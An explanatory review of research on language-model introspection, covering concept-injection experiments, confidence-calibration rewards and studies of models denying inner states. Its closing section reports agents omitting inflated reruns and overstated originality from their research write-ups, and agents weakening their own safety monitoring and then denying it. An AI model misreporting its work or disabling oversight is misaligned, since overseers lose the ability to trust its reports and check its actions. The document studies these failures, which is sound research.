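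Guesswork can't easily explain these results. A model can't infer random weights from common sense about what people want in a condo, and when the team asked the original, untrained models, their answers had almost no correlation with the planted weights. The trained models also couldn't look back at their own choices, because those were in other conversations. An outsider with enough of those choices could estimate the weights, as the team did to measure them, so the models have privileged access only compared with someone who sees a single conversation.

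According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose as if price mattered a great deal may also have stored in it the fact that it cares about price. The model would then be recalling something about itself, as a person might recall being left-handed, rather than observing how it makes a decision. To separate recall from observation, researchers would have to alter the hidden states behind a particular decision, without changing the text or the stored knowledge, and see whether the model's report changed too.

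## Can models detect changes made to their internal states?

In concept injection experiments, researchers alter a model's hidden states while it reads a fixed text, then ask whether it noticed anything. A model that answers correctly more often than chance must be using something internal, but researchers disagree about what that is.

### Injecting a concept

The first step is to find a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave models requests such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded the hidden state at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average hidden state for the same request about other words removes what the requests have in common and leaves a list of numbers, or vector, for bread. If researchers add enough of this vector to the hidden states in an ordinary conversation, the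 model starts to bring up bread.

The researchers then choose a layer and a strength, and add the vector to the hidden states of some of the tokens. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) writes this step as

h_t ← h_t + α r v

where h_t is the hidden state of token t at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector scaled to a length of 1, r is the typical size of a hidden state at that layer, and α is the strength. Scaling matters because raw concept vectors differ greatly in size between layers. In Gemma 3 27B they grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, according to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026).

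Finally, the researchers ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. They need three figures to score the replies:

detection rate = P(reports an injection | injection)

false-alarm rate = P(reports an injection | no injection)

identification rate = P(names the right concept | injection)

A model that always reports an injection has a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Identifying the injected concept needs a separate score, because a model can name the concept without noticing the injection. For example, if a vector for bread is injected while the model writes "I am thinking about", the next word may well be "bread". It is harder to explain a report of an injection as a direct effect of the vector, since a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection.

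Models that take images could also mistake an injected concept for something in the picture. *Did I See It or Think It?* therefore uses a prompt with separate questions about what the main visible object is, whether a concept was injected, and which one. A model shown a picture of a laptop can then report that the concept "airplane" was injected without claiming to see an airplane.

### Lindsey's results on Claude

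Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, and told them in the prompt that researchers might inject thoughts. To succeed, a model had to report an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then name the concept correctly. At the best injection strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the model), Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

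With zero false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The 20% is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the layer and strength that worked best. Even so, the reports clearly depended on the injection. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 immediately reported detecting an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. It also described the thought as "overly intense", a detail Lindsey warns it may have made up.

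The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only nine out of 100. Detection also depended on the model being told what to look for. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. This ability would therefore be of little help to an operator worried about unexpected tampering.

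Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier hidden states to judge whether they meant to say something. Software that calls a model can write part of the model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". The model usually called this answer an accident. But when Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states before the prefilled word, the model more often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect.

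So the model uses earlier hidden states to judge whether a word was its own. It might be checking a record of what it intended to say, or the injection may have made "bread" seem to fit the passage, as a sentence about a bakery would. In either case, someone who can alter the hidden states can make the model accept words it didn't choose as its own.

In the last experiment, models were told to think, or not to think, about something unrelated, such as aquariums, while copying out a sentence. Their hidden states resembled the aquarium vector somewhat in both cases, but in every model the resemblance was stronger when the instruction was to think about aquariums. Because the prompt names the target, this task is easier than the neurofeedback experiment in which Aoki and colleagues found only small effects. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

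### The components behind a report

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Claude's hidden states, but they can look for a similar ability in open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues, whose advisers included Lindsey, did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They injected vectors for 500 concepts, and Gemma reported about 39% of the injections with no false alarms. The rate varied by concept, from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees".

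Macar and colleagues used a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many simpler components, called features. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, just after the injection, suppress the gates. These "evidence carriers" become more active as the injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but they act on the same gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model stops saying "No".

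To test this account, the team injected concepts but reset the gates to their normal values, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25% of the time. The gates therefore help cause the model's report, and anything else that suppresses them could cause a false report.

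This ability seems to come from a particular kind of training. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Further training on the better replies alone didn't produce the ability, and reversing the pairs made the model report injections more often when there were none.

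Chat training may also suppress this ability. A single direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses a request, and Macar and colleagues suspected that the training that teaches models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. They removed the refusal direction from Gemma and used a weaker injection. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that Gemma both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

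Gemma might have become better at noticing injections or just more willing to report them. Signal detection theory offers a rough check. After the change,

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) ≈ 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8

Before the change, the observed false-alarm rate was zero, which gives no finite d′. But if the true rate was 0.1%, d′ was z(0.108) − z(0.001), or about 1.85. The figures are therefore compatible with no change in sensitivity, which fits the team's view that the model could already detect injections but mostly didn't say so. The model's greater willingness to report injections also leads to more false alarms. If one conversation in a hundred contained an injection, about 92% of this model's alarms would be false.

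### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. The absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because trials without an injection wouldn't have this bias. Correctly naming the injected concept doesn't rule it out either, because the vector is still active after the model says "yes" and can make it produce the concept's name.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this push in Llama 3.1 8B. Let D be the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". Ignoring all other words,

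P(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

When Llama was asked whether it had detected an injected thought, its D averaged −3.96 without an injection. A strong injection at the first layer raised D by 3.19. The same injection raised D by 3.22 on factual questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. One measure had suggested that Llama detected 97% of the strong injections, but it counted any shift towards "YES" as a success. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in the same model and notes that it may not arise in larger models.

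Lindsey had checked for such a push by injecting concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and Claude didn't say "yes" any more often. But counting answers can miss a real push. With Hahami and colleagues' figures, the probability of "YES" on the detection question rises from about 2% to 32%. Suppose D starts at −10 on a factual question. The same push then raises the probability of "YES" from about 0.005% to 0.1%, too small a change to notice in a few hundred answers. So Lindsey's check rules out a push strong enough to overturn obvious facts, but not a weaker one that changes a less certain answer.

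A bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model locate an injection, so Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even this small model therefore has usable information about injections.

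Both abilities were best in the first few layers and fell to chance in later ones, whereas injections in Claude worked best about two thirds of the way through. An injection near the first layer is also close to a change in the words, because the hidden states there have had little processing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly addresses this concern. Three models could locate an injected token among ten candidates more often than chance. Accuracy was low when the researchers replaced a token with the concept's own word and injected nothing, so the models were not just finding where the concept appeared.

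Two findings from Gemma are also evidence against the idea that injection simply pushes the model toward answering "yes". Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concept vectors and then its exact opposite. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two should trigger it, but both did for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts. Disabling the features that most strongly promote "Yes" also made no meaningful difference. However, many of the gates are features that respond around negative answers in general. Suppressing them might make the model less likely to answer "no" to other questions too, and the mechanism would then help explain the push rather than be an alternative to it.

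### How much depends on the prompt

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether there had been an injection. The model could still draw on its stored computations from the first exchange, but the vector was no longer active when it answered.

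When the prompt only described the set-up, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The team then added a document that explained how a model can draw on its earlier computations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The average probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The model's hidden states also contained more information about the injection than its answers showed. The team converted hidden states from earlier layers into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final two or three layers. A test that counts only "yes" and "no" answers would miss this signal.

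Greater accuracy in the prompt does not explain why the document helped. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged the share of injections the model reported and the share of ordinary trials in which it said "no". With the document, this average was 70% when the prompt correctly said that researchers had altered the model's activations, and 84% when it wrongly said that they had retrained its weights. The model also scored 84% when given meaningless filler text and a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient". In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced the score from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

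These results are hard to explain as a uniform push towards "yes". An increase from 0.8% to 39.9% means D rose by about 4.4, which would be enough to take a question from 50% to nearly 99%. But on questions of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the model's answers started near 50% and moved by at most eight points. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the question about injection.

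An injection could instead make the model less sure of its answers in general, which would move a confident "no" towards 50%. There is some evidence for this, since answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points. Under some prompts, they shifted more than the answer about injection did. But a loss of confidence alone shouldn't raise the probability of "yes" above 50%, and a score of 84% requires a probability of at least 68% after an injection. So a loss of confidence may explain the headline result of 39.9%, but not the results from the best prompts.

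The team also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. Under the best prompt, the answers read from a late layer carried 1.66 bits of information out of a possible 3.17. The model nearly always recognised "programming" and usually recognised "death" and "truth", but it never recognised "cats" or "bread". Neither a push towards "yes" nor a loss of confidence can explain these results. But the model might recognise "death" just as it would if the first exchange had been about death, without registering that the concept had a different source. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim to have shown second-order monitoring.

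### Noticing that something is wrong

A model can detect a change to its internal state without being able to identify it. According to Macar and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated concept injection on open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly but often made up the concept. Gemma behaves similarly. After Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction, it named the right concept in only about four in ten of its detections. Detection and identification also relied on largely different components, in different layers.

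A scoring rule that requires both detection and identification can therefore hide a model's ability to detect changes. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result under such a rule and suggests this as the reason. Lindsey's rule also required both, and Opus 4.1 met it about a fifth of the time, so detection without identification can't fully explain Claude's results. But if the two abilities are separate, a model may succeed by detecting that something is unusual and then producing a word supplied by the active vector. That would be less impressive than recognising that it has an unexpected thought about bread.

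Lederman and Mahowald also tested one explanation for these detections. An active bread vector makes the model predict text about bread, so an ordinary prompt about something else may fit its predictions poorly. They found that this could account for some of the detections but not all.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish changes to their hidden states from changes to the text. They added a condition in which they manipulated only the prompt. A model that observes its own states should be able to tell a strange text from an injection into its hidden states. The models could not do so reliably, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the models are detecting anomalies in general.

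General anomaly detection would explain why some models detect an injection but misname it, and why Claude occasionally detects random vectors, which have no meaning to identify. It would also explain why Qwen did no worse when the prompt described the wrong kind of tampering. On this account, the models have privileged access but lack the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues also require.

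It doesn't explain how models name the right concept, which requires some further process. It also doesn't directly explain another of Lindsey's results. Lindsey injected an unrelated word while a model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, so the injected word hadn't simply replaced what they had read. But a model could name the injected word by picking whichever active concept doesn't belong to the sentence, without any record of where that concept came from.

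If the clinic used a general anomaly detector to catch tampering with its assistant, a very strange message from a patient would also set it off, and the assistant couldn't identify which of the two had happened.

### Training a model to detect injections

Training can make models much better at detecting such changes. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven chat models to report injections, and Hahami and colleagues note that the method works at seven billion parameters. On concepts absent from its training, the best model detected 95.5% of injections, named 71.2% of the concepts and raised no false alarms. A model far smaller than Claude can evidently learn to use the traces an injection leaves.

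This doesn't show that ordinary models use those traces, because training on thousands of labelled injections could have created a new ability to detect injections. Fonseca Rivera's analysis is compatible with that, since the trained models turned many different injected vectors towards a single shared "detection" direction by the final layer. The models had also gained what Nelson and Narens call monitoring without gaining control. Detecting injections didn't protect them, and on tests of factual knowledge and safety, injected vectors changed their behaviour more than they changed the original models'.

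The skill also seems narrow. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect every injection and name 84% of the concepts. Training on detection alone did little to improve identification, and neither kind of training did much to improve the model's ability to control a concept in its own hidden states. Training that gave the model a general view of its internal states should have improved all of these abilities.

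A lighter intervention is better evidence of an ability that was already there. Macar and colleagues left Gemma's weights unchanged and trained a single fixed vector, which they added at one layer. Detection rose by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. One constant vector can't add many new mechanisms, so it probably made Gemma more likely to report what its existing components had detected. Those components could still be a general anomaly detector.

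### The evidence in December 2026

In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research, reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results rival explanations could account for. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. The results are also harder to interpret because chat models tend to deny having mental states, which can hide an ability to introspect and make false alarms look rarer.

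Shiller's conclusion depends partly on the premise that we shouldn't assume current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who expected introspection to emerge as models improve could read the same results more favourably, especially since Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best.

Experiments on open models can't establish whether Claude is different. Outsiders can ask a closed model about its thoughts but can't inject anything into its hidden states, so only the leading companies can test the most plausible candidates. Shiller argues that researchers with this access now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. Anthropic could start by repeating Lindsey's experiment on its current models with two of the stricter controls. It could measure how far an injection shifts the "yes" and "no" scores on factual questions, and test whether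 the models can tell an injection from an odd prompt.

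## What does training a model to judge itself teach it?

Training can teach a model to detect injections, but a clinic would rather have an assistant trained to report how likely its answers are to be right. Ordinary training discourages such reports because it rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers this way. A developer who tunes a model to do well on those nine is also tuning it to guess.

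They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for answering under three marking schemes. "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point off if wrong (target 50%) | 9 points off if wrong (target 90%) |
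|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, the model should answer even when it is probably wrong. With a 90% target, it should answer only in the last row.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. This usually has the same flaw, since the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. Afterwards, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37 and a type-2 area of 0.50, the same as a model that always says "100%" and is right 63% of the time. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46,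 which is also what a model would get by always saying "100%".

Developers can instead give partial credit for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. But a fixed reward teaches the model a fixed cut-off for answering. If abstaining earns 0.3 points, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 30%, which is much too low for use in a clinic. A model that states an honest probability would let each user choose a cut-off.

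### Making honesty the best policy

Damani and colleagues added a penalty based on the Brier score to the usual reward. If q is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

When the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best on average by stating q = p. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 for saying "60%" and only 0.20 for saying "100%". A rule under which honesty earns the highest average reward is called a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and y, the rule would not be proper. The average penalty would be 0.40 for saying "100%" and 0.48 for saying "60%", so the model would do better by exaggerating its confidence.

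An honest model earns p², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some proper scoring rules lack this property. The logarithmic penalty, for example, grows without limit as the model's stated confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Under this penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 by answering honestly, but could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit weaknesses in confidence rewards on practical datasets.

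The Brier reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward for answering or abstaining at a given target over every target from 0 to 1. The result is 2qy − q², which is Damani and colleagues' formula multiplied out. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score without reinforcement learning, by adjusting the probabilities of the tokens a model uses to state its confidence.

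The new reward lowered Qwen's calibration error to 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and left its accuracy almost unchanged at 62%. On the other six sets, its calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the ordinarily trained model but still large. The type-2 area was 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on the others, so the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

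A scoring rule can train a model to report the information it has about its chances of being right, but it can't supply that information. If a model's only information is that it gets about 60% of questions right, it scores best by reporting "60%" every time, which helps the clinic's nurse no more than the invented Model A does. On the training task, the token probabilities of Damani and colleagues' ordinarily trained model were far too high, but they separated right from wrong answers slightly better (0.72) than the new model's stated confidence did. On the other tasks, the new model's stated confidence did better, by 0.68 to 0.60, so the model had learned more than to report information it already had. Some of what it learned may have been about the text, though. The team had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third, and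 a model can detect missing evidence without monitoring itself.

When a model's confidence poorly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, withholding doubtful answers also removes many right ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a type-2 area of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an area of 0.85, near the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it had to withhold about 28%.

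### Consistency in place of correctness

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn when they are trained to predict their own accuracy. They gave ten open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, to be answered without reasoning first. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of each model, together with a probe on its hidden states, to predict this probability before the model answered. The test questions came from categories left out of the training, such as ophthalmology and philosophy.

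Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. Some of this rise may come from measuring confidence differently, because the team compared a stated number before training with a probe afterwards, as they acknowledge. Miao and Ungar's results suggest that a model can have a much better estimate than the one it states. The trained copies could also no longer answer questions, so each was predicting the performance of the original model.

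The more important finding is what the predictions followed. Besides accuracy, Yax and colleagues measured output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's probabilities are on a single option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option, right or wrong. Take a question about drug doses with four options:

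| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 97% | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 25% | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 1% | 0.88 |

A model that uses consistency to predict its accuracy will do well in the first two cases and very badly in the third, where it reliably picks the same wrong dose. A graph of its predicted accuracy against its actual accuracy is U-shaped, because the model predicts high accuracy both for questions it nearly always gets right and for questions it nearly always gets wrong.

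Qwen3.5-9B showed this pattern when it was trained on medical questions and tested on medical topics left out of its training. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions. Most of the other models behaved similarly on medicine and science.

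The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training material, since it used easy multiplication and the training questions included easy addition and harder multiplication. The arithmetic-trained models' predictions went back to following consistency when the models were tested on science and medicine. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

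The models' predictions also began to follow consistency early in training, and accuracy only later. They followed accuracy on the science and medical questions used in training but not on the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues call the first signal a first-person form of metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They call the second third-person, because the model learns its track record much as an observer would. For example, a nurse who had marked the assistant's answers for a month might also know that it was bad at children's doses.

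The team checked whether the probe was simply picking up the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer, by retraining the models with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match to accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared. But the predictions still followed consistency on science and medicine, so the consistency signal doesn't come only from the answer probabilities.

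"First-person" may still claim too much. Establishing privileged access would take the comparison with input-only classifiers that Singh and colleagues ran on other tasks.

Either way, this training is unlikely to expose a false belief that the clinic's assistant holds firmly, unless the training included similar questions. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction before the answer, whereas Gemma caught about a third of its wrong trivia answers when it evaluated them afterwards.

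### Rewarding a model for judging its own confidence

Some researchers deliberately train models to report how consistent their answers are. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) wanted a model's stated confidence to match its "intrinsic" confidence, meaning how well its repeated answers to a question agree, whether or not they are right.

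During training, the model writes 32 replies to each question and attaches a confidence number to every sentence. Another language model checks each sentence against the resampled replies, which gives the sentence an intrinsic confidence g_i. If c_i is the stated confidence and the reply has N sentences, the main reward is

r_faith = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (c_i − g_i)²]

This reward works like the Brier score, but with agreement in place of correctness. It has a weight of 12 in the total reward. Correctness and calibration against correctness each have a weight of 1, and there is also a smaller reward for the format of the reply.

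Training then strengthens replies that score above the average for their group and weakens those that score below it. The new step is to ask the model how well it thinks its confidence numbers match its internal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team compares this prediction, F_pred, with F_gold, the share of sentences for which c_i and g_i differ by less than 0.10:

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

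If a reply's weighted faithfulness reward, f, is above the group average, the team multiplies the difference by 1 + Z:

adjusted difference = (f − average f) × (1 + Z)

Replies below the average get no multiplier. Suppose a reply is 2 points above the average and half of its sentences had accurate confidence numbers. If the model predicted 0.5, Z is 1 and the reply counts as 4 points above the average. If it predicted 0.9, Z is 0.84 and the reply counts as 3.68 points above.

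The multiplier applies only to replies whose confidence numbers are better than average, which closes a loophole. If accurate self-assessment earned a separate reward, the model could state bad confidence numbers, predict that they were bad and collect the reward.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. Their faithfulness score has a maximum of 1, and a model whose stated confidence is random or constant scores about 0.5.

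| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

These gains are large and carried over to tasks unlike trivia, but it's less clear that they come from the self-assessment. In the example above, a prediction that is off by 0.4 reduces the boosted difference by only 8%, so most above-average replies get nearly double weight however well the model judged itself. The result also depended on the exact formula. When the team replaced the square in Z with the plain distance, which still rewards accurate self-assessment, Llama scored 0.77, no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Giving every above-average reply the same multiplier would help show how much the self-assessment contributes.

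Success at this task also doesn't fix the U-shaped error. A model that picks the same wrong dose every time earns the full faithfulness reward for saying "100%", and the small rewards for correctness only partly offset this. After training, Llama answered only 41% of questions correctly. Liu and colleagues warn that better self-assessment does not replace verification.

### Teaching a model what to say about itself

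The instructions in this training told the models that they had "perfect privileged access" to their internal confidence. Nobody has established that any model has such access, but a model trained with these instructions may well claim to have it. Training could equally teach a model to deny having inner states, regardless of what states it has.

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) argues that companies already do this and that it makes models less trustworthy about themselves. DeTure analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 for each. In each conversation, DeTure asked the model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, then had it respond to that prompt. The model then described the "texture" of its thinking and rated the experience on 16 scales, such as from "simulated" to "authentic". A language model judged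 whether each reply denied having preferences or experiences.

The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first replies and denied inner experience in 18.0% of final ones. Of the 115 models, 84 had denial rates of 25% or less at both stages. Rates differed greatly between companies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models issued denials 82% to 95% of the time at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of first replies and denied inner experience in 85% of final ones.

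These differences make it likely that training strongly influences what models say about themselves. Otherwise, Qwen and Llama models, which have broadly similar designs, would have to differ enormously in their inner lives and report this accurately. But DeTure compared only finished models, so the study can't show which part of training is responsible or whether a company intended the result. Models from different companies also differ in their training text, abilities and general style. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would give much better evidence. The makers of OLMo, another family with high denial rates, have released the versions of a later model needed for this comparison.

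The study provides even less support for the claim that the denials are false. As DeTure acknowledges, it has no independent measure of whether a model has preferences or experiences. A model's choice of writing prompt doesn't show that it has either, since a model asked to choose can produce a plausible choice without enjoying anything. The final survey also opened with a summary of recent research on introspection in models, which may have encouraged them to describe an inner life. Llama's near-total lack of denials may therefore be as much a product of training and prompting as Qwen's denials.

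DeTure's other evidence has similar problems. Conversations that began with a denial ended with one 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for other conversations. DeTure takes this as a sign of how stable denial training is, but the figures pool all the models. If some models almost always deny and others almost never do, this pattern will appear even if the first reply has no effect on the last.

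The title refers to a finding that models which denied having preferences still chose prompts about thresholds, archives and erased memories. A language model that analysed 100 of these prompts described them as "consciousness with the serial numbers filed off". Without a matching analysis of prompts from the other models, we can't tell whether these themes are related to denial or are just what language models produce when asked to be imaginative.

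DeTure's most important claim for self-monitoring is that training a model to deny its inner states makes its other self-reports less accurate. DeTure infers this from research in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, and lists a direct test as future work. The preferences that Plunkett and colleagues planted in models would suit such a test, because researchers know what those preferences are. They could train one copy of a model to deny having experiences and another to affirm them, then check whether either copy became worse at reporting a planted preference, such as how heavily it weighs the price of a condo.

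## Do models report their own errors and misconduct?

A confidence rating covers a single answer, but models increasingly work as agents. An agent may spend hours on a task, using software tools, and then write a summary of what it did. Its user often reads only the summary.

Suppose the clinic's manager asks the assistant to check 400 patients' medicine lists overnight against new guidance. In the morning it reports that it checked all 400, although 30 of the files never opened. The assistant may not have noticed, or it may have noticed and left this out of its summary. Worse, if the manager had told it not to change any prescriptions, it might recognise that a change was forbidden and make it anyway.

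These failures need different remedies. An assistant that misses the unopened files has failed at monitoring, in Nelson and Narens' sense. If it notices them but doesn't mention them, the fault is in its reporting, and better monitoring won't help. If it makes a change that it judges to be forbidden, it has failed at control. The manager can't tell from the summary alone which failure occurred. She needs a log of the assistant's actions and some evidence of what it had noticed at the time. The best evidence is usually the reasoning that many models write out before they act, called the chain of thought. But this reasoning is also a self-report and may leave things out.

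### Omissions and denials

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which models left out things that had appeared in their own reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

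Both models still reported inflated results. They had repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, so the best run looked like progress. If a useless method is run ten times, the best result will on average beat the typical one by about one and a half standard deviations. The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all.

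Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Confusion seems the least likely, at least about the reruns, since both models had written down what was wrong with the reruns. But a model can lose track of what it wrote many hours earlier, so the omission wasn't necessarily a deliberate lie.

The write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were, though the models' reasoning showed that they had built on existing work. Little in either write-up was directly untrue; the problems were omissions, which someone checking sentence by sentence would probably have missed. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

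An agent can also deny an act outright. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe.

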